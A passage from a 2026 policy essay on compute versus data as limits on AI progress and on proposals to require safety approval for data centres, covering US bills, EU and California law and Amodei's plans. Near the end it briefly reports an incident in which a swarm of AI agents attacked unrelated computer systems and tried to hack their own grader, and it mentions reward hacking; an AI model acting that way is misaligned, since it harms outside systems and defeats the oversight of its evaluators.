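where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number processed including repeats, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same loss. Suppose that a developer trains four times on a billion tokens and gets the loss that 3.4 billion fresh tokens would have given. Then η = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, so a repeated token was worth four fifths of a new one.

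In the main experiments, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after roughly 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is between five and six epochs for a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300. A developer who stopped there would have the equivalent of 3.3 times the original text in the first case and 5.8 times in the second, so the factor of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues assumed still looks reasonable.

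Repetition also has a cost that grows with the size of the model. Compared with fresh text and equal compute, Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss, in bits per byte, was about

0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N / U

and R is the number of epochs. A model with 300 million parameters that makes five passes over 6 billion tokens has z = 0.2 and a penalty of about 0.004. With only 600 million tokens, z is 2 and the penalty is about 0.043, twelve times as large.

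Developers who run out of new text can repeat what they have, but larger models benefit from fewer repetitions. When Chai and Xiong held the text fixed, the best number of epochs, or passes through the text, fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about four for one of 2 billion. With half a billion tokens, their fitted optimum was a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, using more compute for either a larger model or more passes raised the loss. The Chinchilla formula doesn't predict this because it treats every token as new.

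This is the best experimental evidence for the data view, since it describes a point at which more chips are useless. The models were tiny by current standards, though, and the exact epoch counts may not carry over to a model thousands of times larger. Chai and Xiong also used only one training recipe. They note that other researchers have lowered the loss attainable from a fixed body of text by using regularisation (which discourages a model from memorising), augmenting the data, and combining several models. Training several models instead of one uses more compute to make up for missing text.

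### Synthetic text and tasks for reinforcement learning

Models already generate text on a scale comparable to the web. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on such text has had mixed results. Models trained repeatedly on model output can lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data has worked best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned geometry entirely from synthetic data.

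Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of checking, and it has produced large gains without any improvement in how well the underlying model predicts text. The loss figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese-language account of Kaplan's post. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
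|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text. Training on more web pages would not have produced that result. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

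Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text, each with a reliable way of scoring the answer. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. People who think data is the limit could fairly say that good tasks are now in short supply, rather than text. But a company can make tasks to order, increasingly with the help of its own models, so there is no fixed stock to use up. The limits are the labour needed to design and check the tasks and the compute needed to train on them.

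### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

The case for better methods gained a lot of support in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of those advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that he also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no restrictions on the pace of its research.

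Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If that is right, Anthropic has since trained better models with less compute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9 × 10^26 FLOP, yet its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 176.4 on AECI, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5 (177.4) and Claude Fable 5.2 (179.4).

That comparison needs several caveats. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's in public ones. Its statement covered only "most" models, and Nesov thinks that Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure.

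The compute counted for training a model can also leave out earlier work that the model depended on. Nesov suggests that some Opus models may have learned partly from the output of a larger Anthropic model. If so, their training runs depended on a larger one, and a company without the larger model couldn't repeat them with the same amount of compute. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how often this happened.

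OpenAI's figures point to a sudden improvement in pretraining as well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the model losses OpenAI had published, which were measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Better methods could explain this, but so could more compute or more code in the training data. Scores on capability indices have not accelerated to match, and researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

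### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually express progress in algorithmic efficiency as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates this factor at about six. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to full marks, so the researchers built a statistical model that links many of them. It assigns a capability to each AI model and a difficulty to each benchmark, and finds the values that best explain the scores. This puts old and new models on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, so the researchers could compare how much training compute each generation needed to reach the same capability.

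An earlier estimate of the efficiency gain, which Villalobos and colleagues cite, was a factor of 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with a range of about 1.3 to 6.3. The claim that methods have dominated depends heavily on which figure is right. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency, that makes a 26-fold increase a year, and methods account for 55% of it on a logarithmic scale. With a 2.5-fold gain, they account for 39%. The share would be much higher for a company whose training runs have stopped growing, as Anthropic's have on the reading above.

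These estimates also rest on the assumption that a better method helps equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had found that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one by one, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. The measured gain from better methods therefore depended partly on having enough chips to benefit from them.

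### Whether research itself needs more compute

People who see compute as the limit can fairly reply that researchers need chips to find better methods, and Kaplan largely agrees. This point matters more as AI systems take over research work, because a company could soon have far more research labour than it has chips to run experiments on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Anthropic expects the trend to lead to a system that can design its own successor, but only "given enough compute".

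The crux is how far extra labour can make up for a lack of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces another and low when each is of little use alone. A common formula, with both inputs given equal weight, is

progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, K is compute and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If compute stays the same and labour multiplies, research speeds up by these factors:

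| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times the labour | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

(At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute.) In the left-hand column, research can never go more than twice as fast, even with unlimited labour. In the right-hand column, a company could make its research much faster with the chips it already has. The elasticity is the point in dispute, and Tadepalli's model, in which ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, assumes a middle value of 1.

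Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, the two were substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas near the frontier, the two were complements. They could not tell from the data which model was right, so the answer depended on whether small experiments are informative enough to test those ideas.

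Davidson took up that question in November 2026. He describes a common way to judge whether automated research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which is to estimate

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement in software makes AI researchers productive enough to find the next one faster. If r is below 1, diminishing returns outweigh that gain in productivity and progress slows. Sceptics object that past efficiency gains look large partly because companies kept adding compute after each discovery, which they couldn't do if their supply of chips were fixed.

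Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. In his made-up example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, which suggests a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should run the new methods on the old budget of 10^25. If the result matches what the old methods would have achieved with 2.5 × 10^25, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

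That correction, measured as a growth rate, lowers r by about a quarter, which would matter a lot if r were only slightly above 1. Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. This is a reasonable guess, but it answers only one of the sceptics' worries. Even if scale hardly distorts the measured gains, researchers may still need many experiments to find them.

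There is little direct evidence from inside the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

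Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, which many people attribute to AI agents helping with research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had also begun improving faster, by a similar amount, in 2024, when agents were too weak to have helped much. OpenAI's speed-up coincided with its adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted the method later. The data are sparse, but if this explanation is right, neither company's record yet shows what happens when research labour grows much faster than compute.

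### Where compute is still a bottleneck

Compute is only a temporary obstacle for a developer who wants to match an existing model. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026. A thousand of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, drawing about 2.5 megawatts, would need two years to train it. If training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the same chips could train an equally good model in 46 days by 2029. If it improves sixfold a year, they would need a little over three days. A small developer might not get the full benefit, because some methods work best at large scale and others stay secret for a time, but these effects would have to be implausibly large to reverse the trend.

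Compute still limits who can build the best model at any given date, because a company with more chips can use the same published methods as everybody else and also run more experiments, more reinforcement learning and larger models. The relevant quantity is the company's total supply of compute over months or years. The size of its final training run is a poor guide if leading developers can get similar results from runs that differ several-fold in compute. Text is not yet a tighter limit than compute, but it could become one for pretraining within a few years, especially if developers keep using many tokens per parameter.

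Compute probably also limits the pace of research, since companies devote so many of their chips to it. Nobody knows how tightly, and once AI systems do most of the research, an elasticity of 0.5 would lead to a completely different future from an elasticity of 2. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed to estimate it, such as how well their newest methods perform on last year's compute. Such figures might well speed up other developers, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could do that.

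## The case for government safety approval of new data centres

If compute limits who can build the best models, a government that decides who may build large data centres can influence who builds those models and on what terms. Supporters of safety approval want governments to use that power, mainly because they fear that companies will create AI systems nobody can control.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont behind the two main American bills, told reporters in September 2026 that it is irresponsible to let AI leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who sponsored the second bill with him, said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". Some people in the industry agree.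 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work) could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong".

Those worries are a reason to regulate AI, but the case for regulating data centres also depends on the hardware used for training. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, those chips sit in a fairly small number of large data centres, and building such a centre requires some kind of government consent. A government could therefore withhold consent until the applicant explained what AI work the site would do and accepted safeguards.

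### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of compute make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models, all of which people can copy and share.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. A company can't hide a gigawatt site with its own substation and rows of chillers, whereas it can write a new training algorithm on a laptop without anyone noticing. Epoch AI already tracks such sites from outside.

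Computing power is excludable, meaning that someone can stop a particular user from having it. A cloud company can refuse to rent chips to a customer, or cut the customer off halfway through a job. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can take them back from the people who downloaded them.

Compute is also quantifiable. Suppose an inspector knows that a site has 10,000 H100 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and that a company used them for 69 days, or about 6 million seconds. The company can't have done more than

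10^4 × 10^15 × (6 × 10^6) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

at that number format, whatever it says about the job. At 40% utilisation the total would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as in the worked example earlier. There is no comparable way to measure how good a company's algorithms are, or how useful its data is.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. A few companies dominate chip design and manufacturing, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Supply is also inelastic, meaning manufacturers can't quickly make more chips when buyers are willing to pay more. If a government persuaded a handful of suppliers not to sell to an unapproved site, the site's owner would have very few other places to buy chips.

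This fourth property is a much better argument for controls on chips than for controls on buildings, because thousands of firms can construct buildings and suitable land is not scarce worldwide. But any government can require approval of sites, since every country can decide what people build on its own land. Only a few countries have a company like ASML or NVIDIA.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

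Sastry and colleagues think that these properties could give governments three capacities, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing advanced AI and how. An official who learns that a company plans a one-gigawatt site for NVIDIA's Rubin chips can work out that it could hold about 400,000 of them. Using the whole site for one training run at 40% utilisation, the company could match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about 17 days. The official would know this a year or more before the company could start the run.

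Allocation means influencing who builds which systems, and when. A government might approve a site for medical research ahead of one for a general-purpose model, spread sites across regions or countries, or approve fewer sites to slow the whole field. Sastry and colleagues also discuss pooling compute in a joint international project.

Some possible ways to enforce the rules are built into the hardware. For example, a regulator could limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Slow links would make a large training run impractical, while smaller jobs within each group could continue. Another method is multiparty control, in which a risky training run can begin only if several parties agree to it.

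None of the dozen mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues describe would require approval before construction. The 19 authors, several of them from OpenAI, recommend no particular policy and say they differ greatly over which mechanisms would be desirable. People who want safety approval for data centres are therefore taking the paper's reasoning a step further.

The paper also describes several risks that apply to government approval of data centres. Monitoring could expose private data or commercial secrets, and a body that decides who gets compute could concentrate power in its own hands or those of the companies it favours. Better algorithms and chips could make a limit on compute obsolete. Some dangerous models, such as specialised military systems, may need little compute. Strict controls would encourage people to smuggle chips, disguise what they are doing, or build separate supply chains.

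Because of these risks, Sastry and colleagues suggest leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protecting privacy by technical means, reviewing the rules regularly, giving the people affected procedural safeguards, and restricting compute only for risks that justify control before any harm has happened. Much of the disagreement about safety approval is about this last condition. People who expect AI accidents to be small and reversible have little reason to accept a veto over construction, but those who think the first serious accident will be a catastrophe can't wait for evidence of harm.

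### Why supporters would act before construction

A regulator could try to control training at several points, such as the sale of chips, the start of a training run or the release of a model. There are three main reasons to begin with the construction of data centres.

First, the site is easy to find. A training run is a job on a computer, so a company could avoid a rule about training runs by not reporting one, but it can't avoid a rule about gigawatt data centres in the same way. A rule about sites therefore depends less on companies' honesty, at least until the building opens and regulators need to know what its chips are doing.

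Builders already need planning permission, so a safety decision could use the same application and some of the same deadlines. This would save only some work, because county planning offices have no staff who could judge an AI developer's safeguards, and another body, probably a national agency, would have to make that part of the decision.

The third and most persuasive reason is that a regulator is in a much stronger position to ask for safeguards before construction, when the company has less money at stake. A company that has to change its plans at that stage loses some design work and perhaps a deposit on land. Once a gigawatt site is running, an order to stop leaves an investment of roughly $44 billion idle, and the owner, its lenders, its tenants and the local workforce all have reasons to fight the order.

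American nuclear regulation works on this principle. A company needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one, though the commission can combine the two. The comparison with AI is limited because a regulator can learn most of a reactor's hazards from its design, whereas the hazards of a data centre depend on software that its tenants may not have written yet.

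Early approval also has to last through years of technical change. Suppose an official approves a site on condition that no training run there exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and the site opens two years later. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a run of that size could then achieve what would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the time of approval. If they become 2.5 times as efficient each year, the figure is about 6 × 10^26. The regulator would need to be able to tighten the conditions later, which would reduce the certainty that builders and lenders would want from early approval.

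### Where the idea came from

The idea of governing AI through its hardware is older than any of the current bills. Sastry and colleagues credit T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to point out the importance of compute for governance. In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers and business leaders signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked governments to impose a moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 if AI companies would not pause voluntarily. The letter did not ask anyone to stop building data centres.

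In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a more detailed design in a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill combined permits with hardware monitoring, according to a summary quoted by thezvi in *RTFB*. A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would have run the system, with civil and criminal liability for violations and special emergency powers. The bill sorted AI systems by risk, so it was mainly a scheme for licensing models, supported by hardware monitoring.

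Of these texts, the earliest to make construction itself wait for AI safety rules is the bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed certain other laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the companion House bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*.

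The definition of an AI data centre takes in all the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, that a single company or corporate group owns or operates. The site must also meet one of two tests:

- its owner or tenants use it to develop or operate AI models "at scale"; or
- its maximum power exceeds 20 megawatts, and its design either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools the hardware with liquid.

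The 20-megawatt threshold applies only to the second test, so a smaller site would still count under the first if its AI work was "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The site in the worked example, at about 19 megawatts, might well count on that basis. A large liquid-cooled supercomputer that forecasts the weather would meet the second test without doing any AI work, even though Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave non-AI computing alone.

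Under the bill, work on these sites "may not commence or proceed", so builders could not start new sites and would have to stop work on half-finished ones. The ban on upgrades also matters, because a company that replaced its H100s with Rubins could triple its compute without using more power. But companies could keep using the chips they already had for any purpose, including training.

The halt would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and met three conditions. First, the federal government must review AI products before release to ensure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". Second, workers must share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses. Third, data centres built or upgraded after the halt must not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change,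 harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must also create union jobs, and the communities affected must have the power to approve or reject them.

None of the conditions for future data centres concerns the AI work done there. After the halt, a builder would have to satisfy the neighbours, the unions and the electricity customers, but would not have to tell anyone whether the site was for training a frontier model. The bill's AI safety test applies only to products before their release, so a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own research might never face it.

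The bill is therefore a halt rather than a safety approval in the sense used here. No official would receive applications or compare sites, so a developer with excellent safeguards would be treated the same as one with none. Only Congress could lift the halt, and it could do so by ordinary repeal whether or not the three conditions had been met, because one Congress can't bind the next.

The Secretary of Energy would check compliance, with powers to issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The U.S. Senate text contains no fines or prison terms. The secretary would also publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, covering eleven subjects that include water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finance. The list omits the number of chips, the compute used for training and the identity of the customers, so inspectors would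 learn far more about a site's cooling chemicals than about its models. The secretary could add the missing subjects, because the list is a minimum.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover product review, workers' share of the gains and conditions on data centres, so probably no country would qualify at first.

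The sponsors present the bill as a safety measure. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's findings are more mixed. Of the ten warnings in its opening list, six concern the replacement of human workers, and only one, from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, gives a probability that AI will wipe people out (10 to 20 percent). Combining these concerns may attract more supporters, but it also means Congress would have to settle a large part of American economic policy before anyone could finish a data centre.

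### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's second bill, which he introduced with Casar in September 2026 (H.R. 10538 in the House), deals with AI systems directly. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up rules and a process for reviewing models.

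The ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only equalled human performance would therefore be illegal, though press accounts mostly describe this provision as a ban on AI that exceeds human ability. The ban also covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

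The bill would also ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them, even for internal use. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to hack into computers, to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions.

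Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The objection is strong, because the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the department would have few frontier models left to license. The sponsors might welcome that, but it seems at odds with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

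The bill would require developers of systems that remained legal to submit plans to the department before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as a permit system for "advanced" AI. The secretary of the department would define that term and could move the threshold as the technology changed, which would help account for improving algorithms. That flexibility would also make it hard for a company ordering chips to know whether it would need a permit to use them.

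Wilkins reports that the bill would require AI laboratories to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. That power would matter most if it also covered cloud companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their capacity from them. The department could then compare a developer's plan with what the chips were running, which the reports required by the moratorium bill would not allow.

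Individuals who violate the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty" (forced dissolution). Wilkins adds that employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness could be difficult to judge fairly, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

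The two bills differ from each other, and from a true safety approval, on most of the main points:

| | Moratorium bill | Superintelligence bill | Safety approval of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress, for all sites at once | Department of Artificial Intelligence | A regulator, site by site |
| What needs permission | Nothing can get it during the halt | Developing and releasing advanced AI | Building a large AI data centre |
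| What the applicant must show | No applications | A development plan, then a model fit for release | The site's planned AI work and safeguards |
| After a refusal | The halt continues | The developer can't proceed or release | The builder can't start |

### After the November election

Neither bill has become law. When Sanders and Casar introduced the superintelligence bill, Cappelletti wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. The Democrats then won the November midterms. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day one". Wilkins reported that the bill was gaining momentum, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it.

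Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The bills would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he regards AI development as a race the United States must win.

Casar seems to have narrowed his aims accordingly. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought that some Republicans might support it. A bill that narrow might not mention data centres. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that Reason points out the September bill uses only once and never defines. Some campaigners for AI safety also want a more modest bill than the original. Brendan Steinhauser,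 who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Licences and treaties that cover large sites

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, who campaign against superintelligence, is one of two proposals from outside government that come closer to regulating the sites themselves. It includes separate licences for training powerful models and for operating large amounts of compute. Cloud companies and data centre operators would need the second licence, which would require them to carry out know-your-customer checks. This is the closest of these designs to a safety approval, because a regulator could refuse an operator on safety grounds. But it is a licence to operate, so a company could spend the money on the building first and argue about the licence later.

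The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twenty-fourth the size of the run in the worked example. To enforce the ban, the treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s need about 30 kilowatts, including cooling, while 20 megawatts would power more than 10,000 of them.

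The difference in scale comes from different aims. A government that wants to know about the next record-breaking model can concentrate on a few dozen huge sites. If it wants to stop anyone from making progress towards superintelligence, it also has to worry about small clusters, especially as algorithms improve. Approval before construction suits the first aim much better, because 16 chips fit in two ordinary servers and need no new building.

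Some supporters hope for an international agreement between these extremes. The superintelligence bill would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call.

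None of these texts proposes a full safety approval for new data centres. A workable one would need a standard for judging applications, and it isn't obvious what that should be. The regulator could reasonably ask the operator to identify its customers, report training runs above a certain size, protect models from theft and admit inspectors. But these are mostly promises about behaviour after the site opens, and a company could make the same promises in an application to train a model. The strongest reason to attach them to the building as well is that a developer might never apply for a model licence, while a builder who needs a gigawatt of power will eventually have to deal with the government.

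## The case for regulating models and developers, or for building faster

Many people who want strict rules for AI would regulate each model and the company that trains it, wherever that company rents its chips, rather than regulate data centres. Other people want governments to help companies finish data centres sooner, for economic reasons or to stay ahead of China. The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of faster construction, and so far it has asked AI companies only for voluntary commitments on safety.

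### Regulating the model and its developer

Chips that train a frontier model one month could analyse hospital scans or handle a shop's customer enquiries the next, and a builder applying for permission may not know how they will be used. An official who rejects a site because of one possible tenant also blocks the other uses, while that tenant can look for chips elsewhere. A model's dangers depend mostly on how its developer trains it, what safeguards the developer adds and who can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several cloud companies at once, so a duty on the developer would cover work that a rule about a single site would miss.

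The most prominent version of this approach is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or deter release. This power would cover only those four risks, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters from theft and report incidents promptly.

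Until 2026 Amodei supported only transparency laws, because he thought legislators couldn't yet tell which risks would matter. Anthropic's own safety policy had shown him the problem with a fixed list of requirements. He writes that minor requirements will very likely take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks never appear on the list. A law is also much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. These problems are a strong argument against putting detailed safety conditions in a building permit, since an official would have to write them a year or two before anybody used the chips.

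Supporters of safety approval can reply that a test before release comes too late for some of the risks Amodei lists. A thief can steal a model's parameters as soon as training ends, and a company can use a model to automate research before releasing it. A power to block releases also has no effect on a model that is never released. This reply is persuasive, but it supports regulating what happens during training, which a government could do without first approving the data centre.

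The comparison with aviation also gives supporters of data centre approval an argument, because the FAA regulates factories as well as aircraft designs. A manufacturer needs a production certificate, and after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency capped Boeing's monthly production of the aircraft. However, the FAA checks that a factory is following a design the agency has already approved, whereas the models a data centre will train usually don't exist yet when somebody applies to build it. The FAA's oversight of factories is therefore closer to inspecting a data centre while it operates than to approving its construction.

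Amodei accepts that governments may need harsher measures if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft. Even then, he doesn't propose requiring government approval for data centres, and he thinks public hostility to them is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties. But his disagreement with those who want approval on safety grounds seems to be partly about how soon AI will become that dangerous.

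### What developers must already do

Europe and California already regulate frontier developers, though neither requires them to get permission before training a model.

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can add models trained with less. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Only the last duty applies to the data centre, and it covers security, not what the chips are used for. The duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable,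 the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This last requirement partly addresses the objection that model rules begin only at release.

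| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Amodei's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Left open |
| Who tests the model | Mainly the developer | The developer | A qualified third party |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Promptly |
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall it | No | Yes, for four kinds of risk |
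| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Left open |

The worked example, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above the European threshold but well below California's. Many of Anthropic's recent models would also fall between the two thresholds, since most took less than 10^26 FLOP. California's law gives officials useful information, but a developer that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute and is determined to release a risky model could treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense.

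### Evaluators inside the company

By September, Amodei no longer thought that testing finished models was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

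His plan has three steps:

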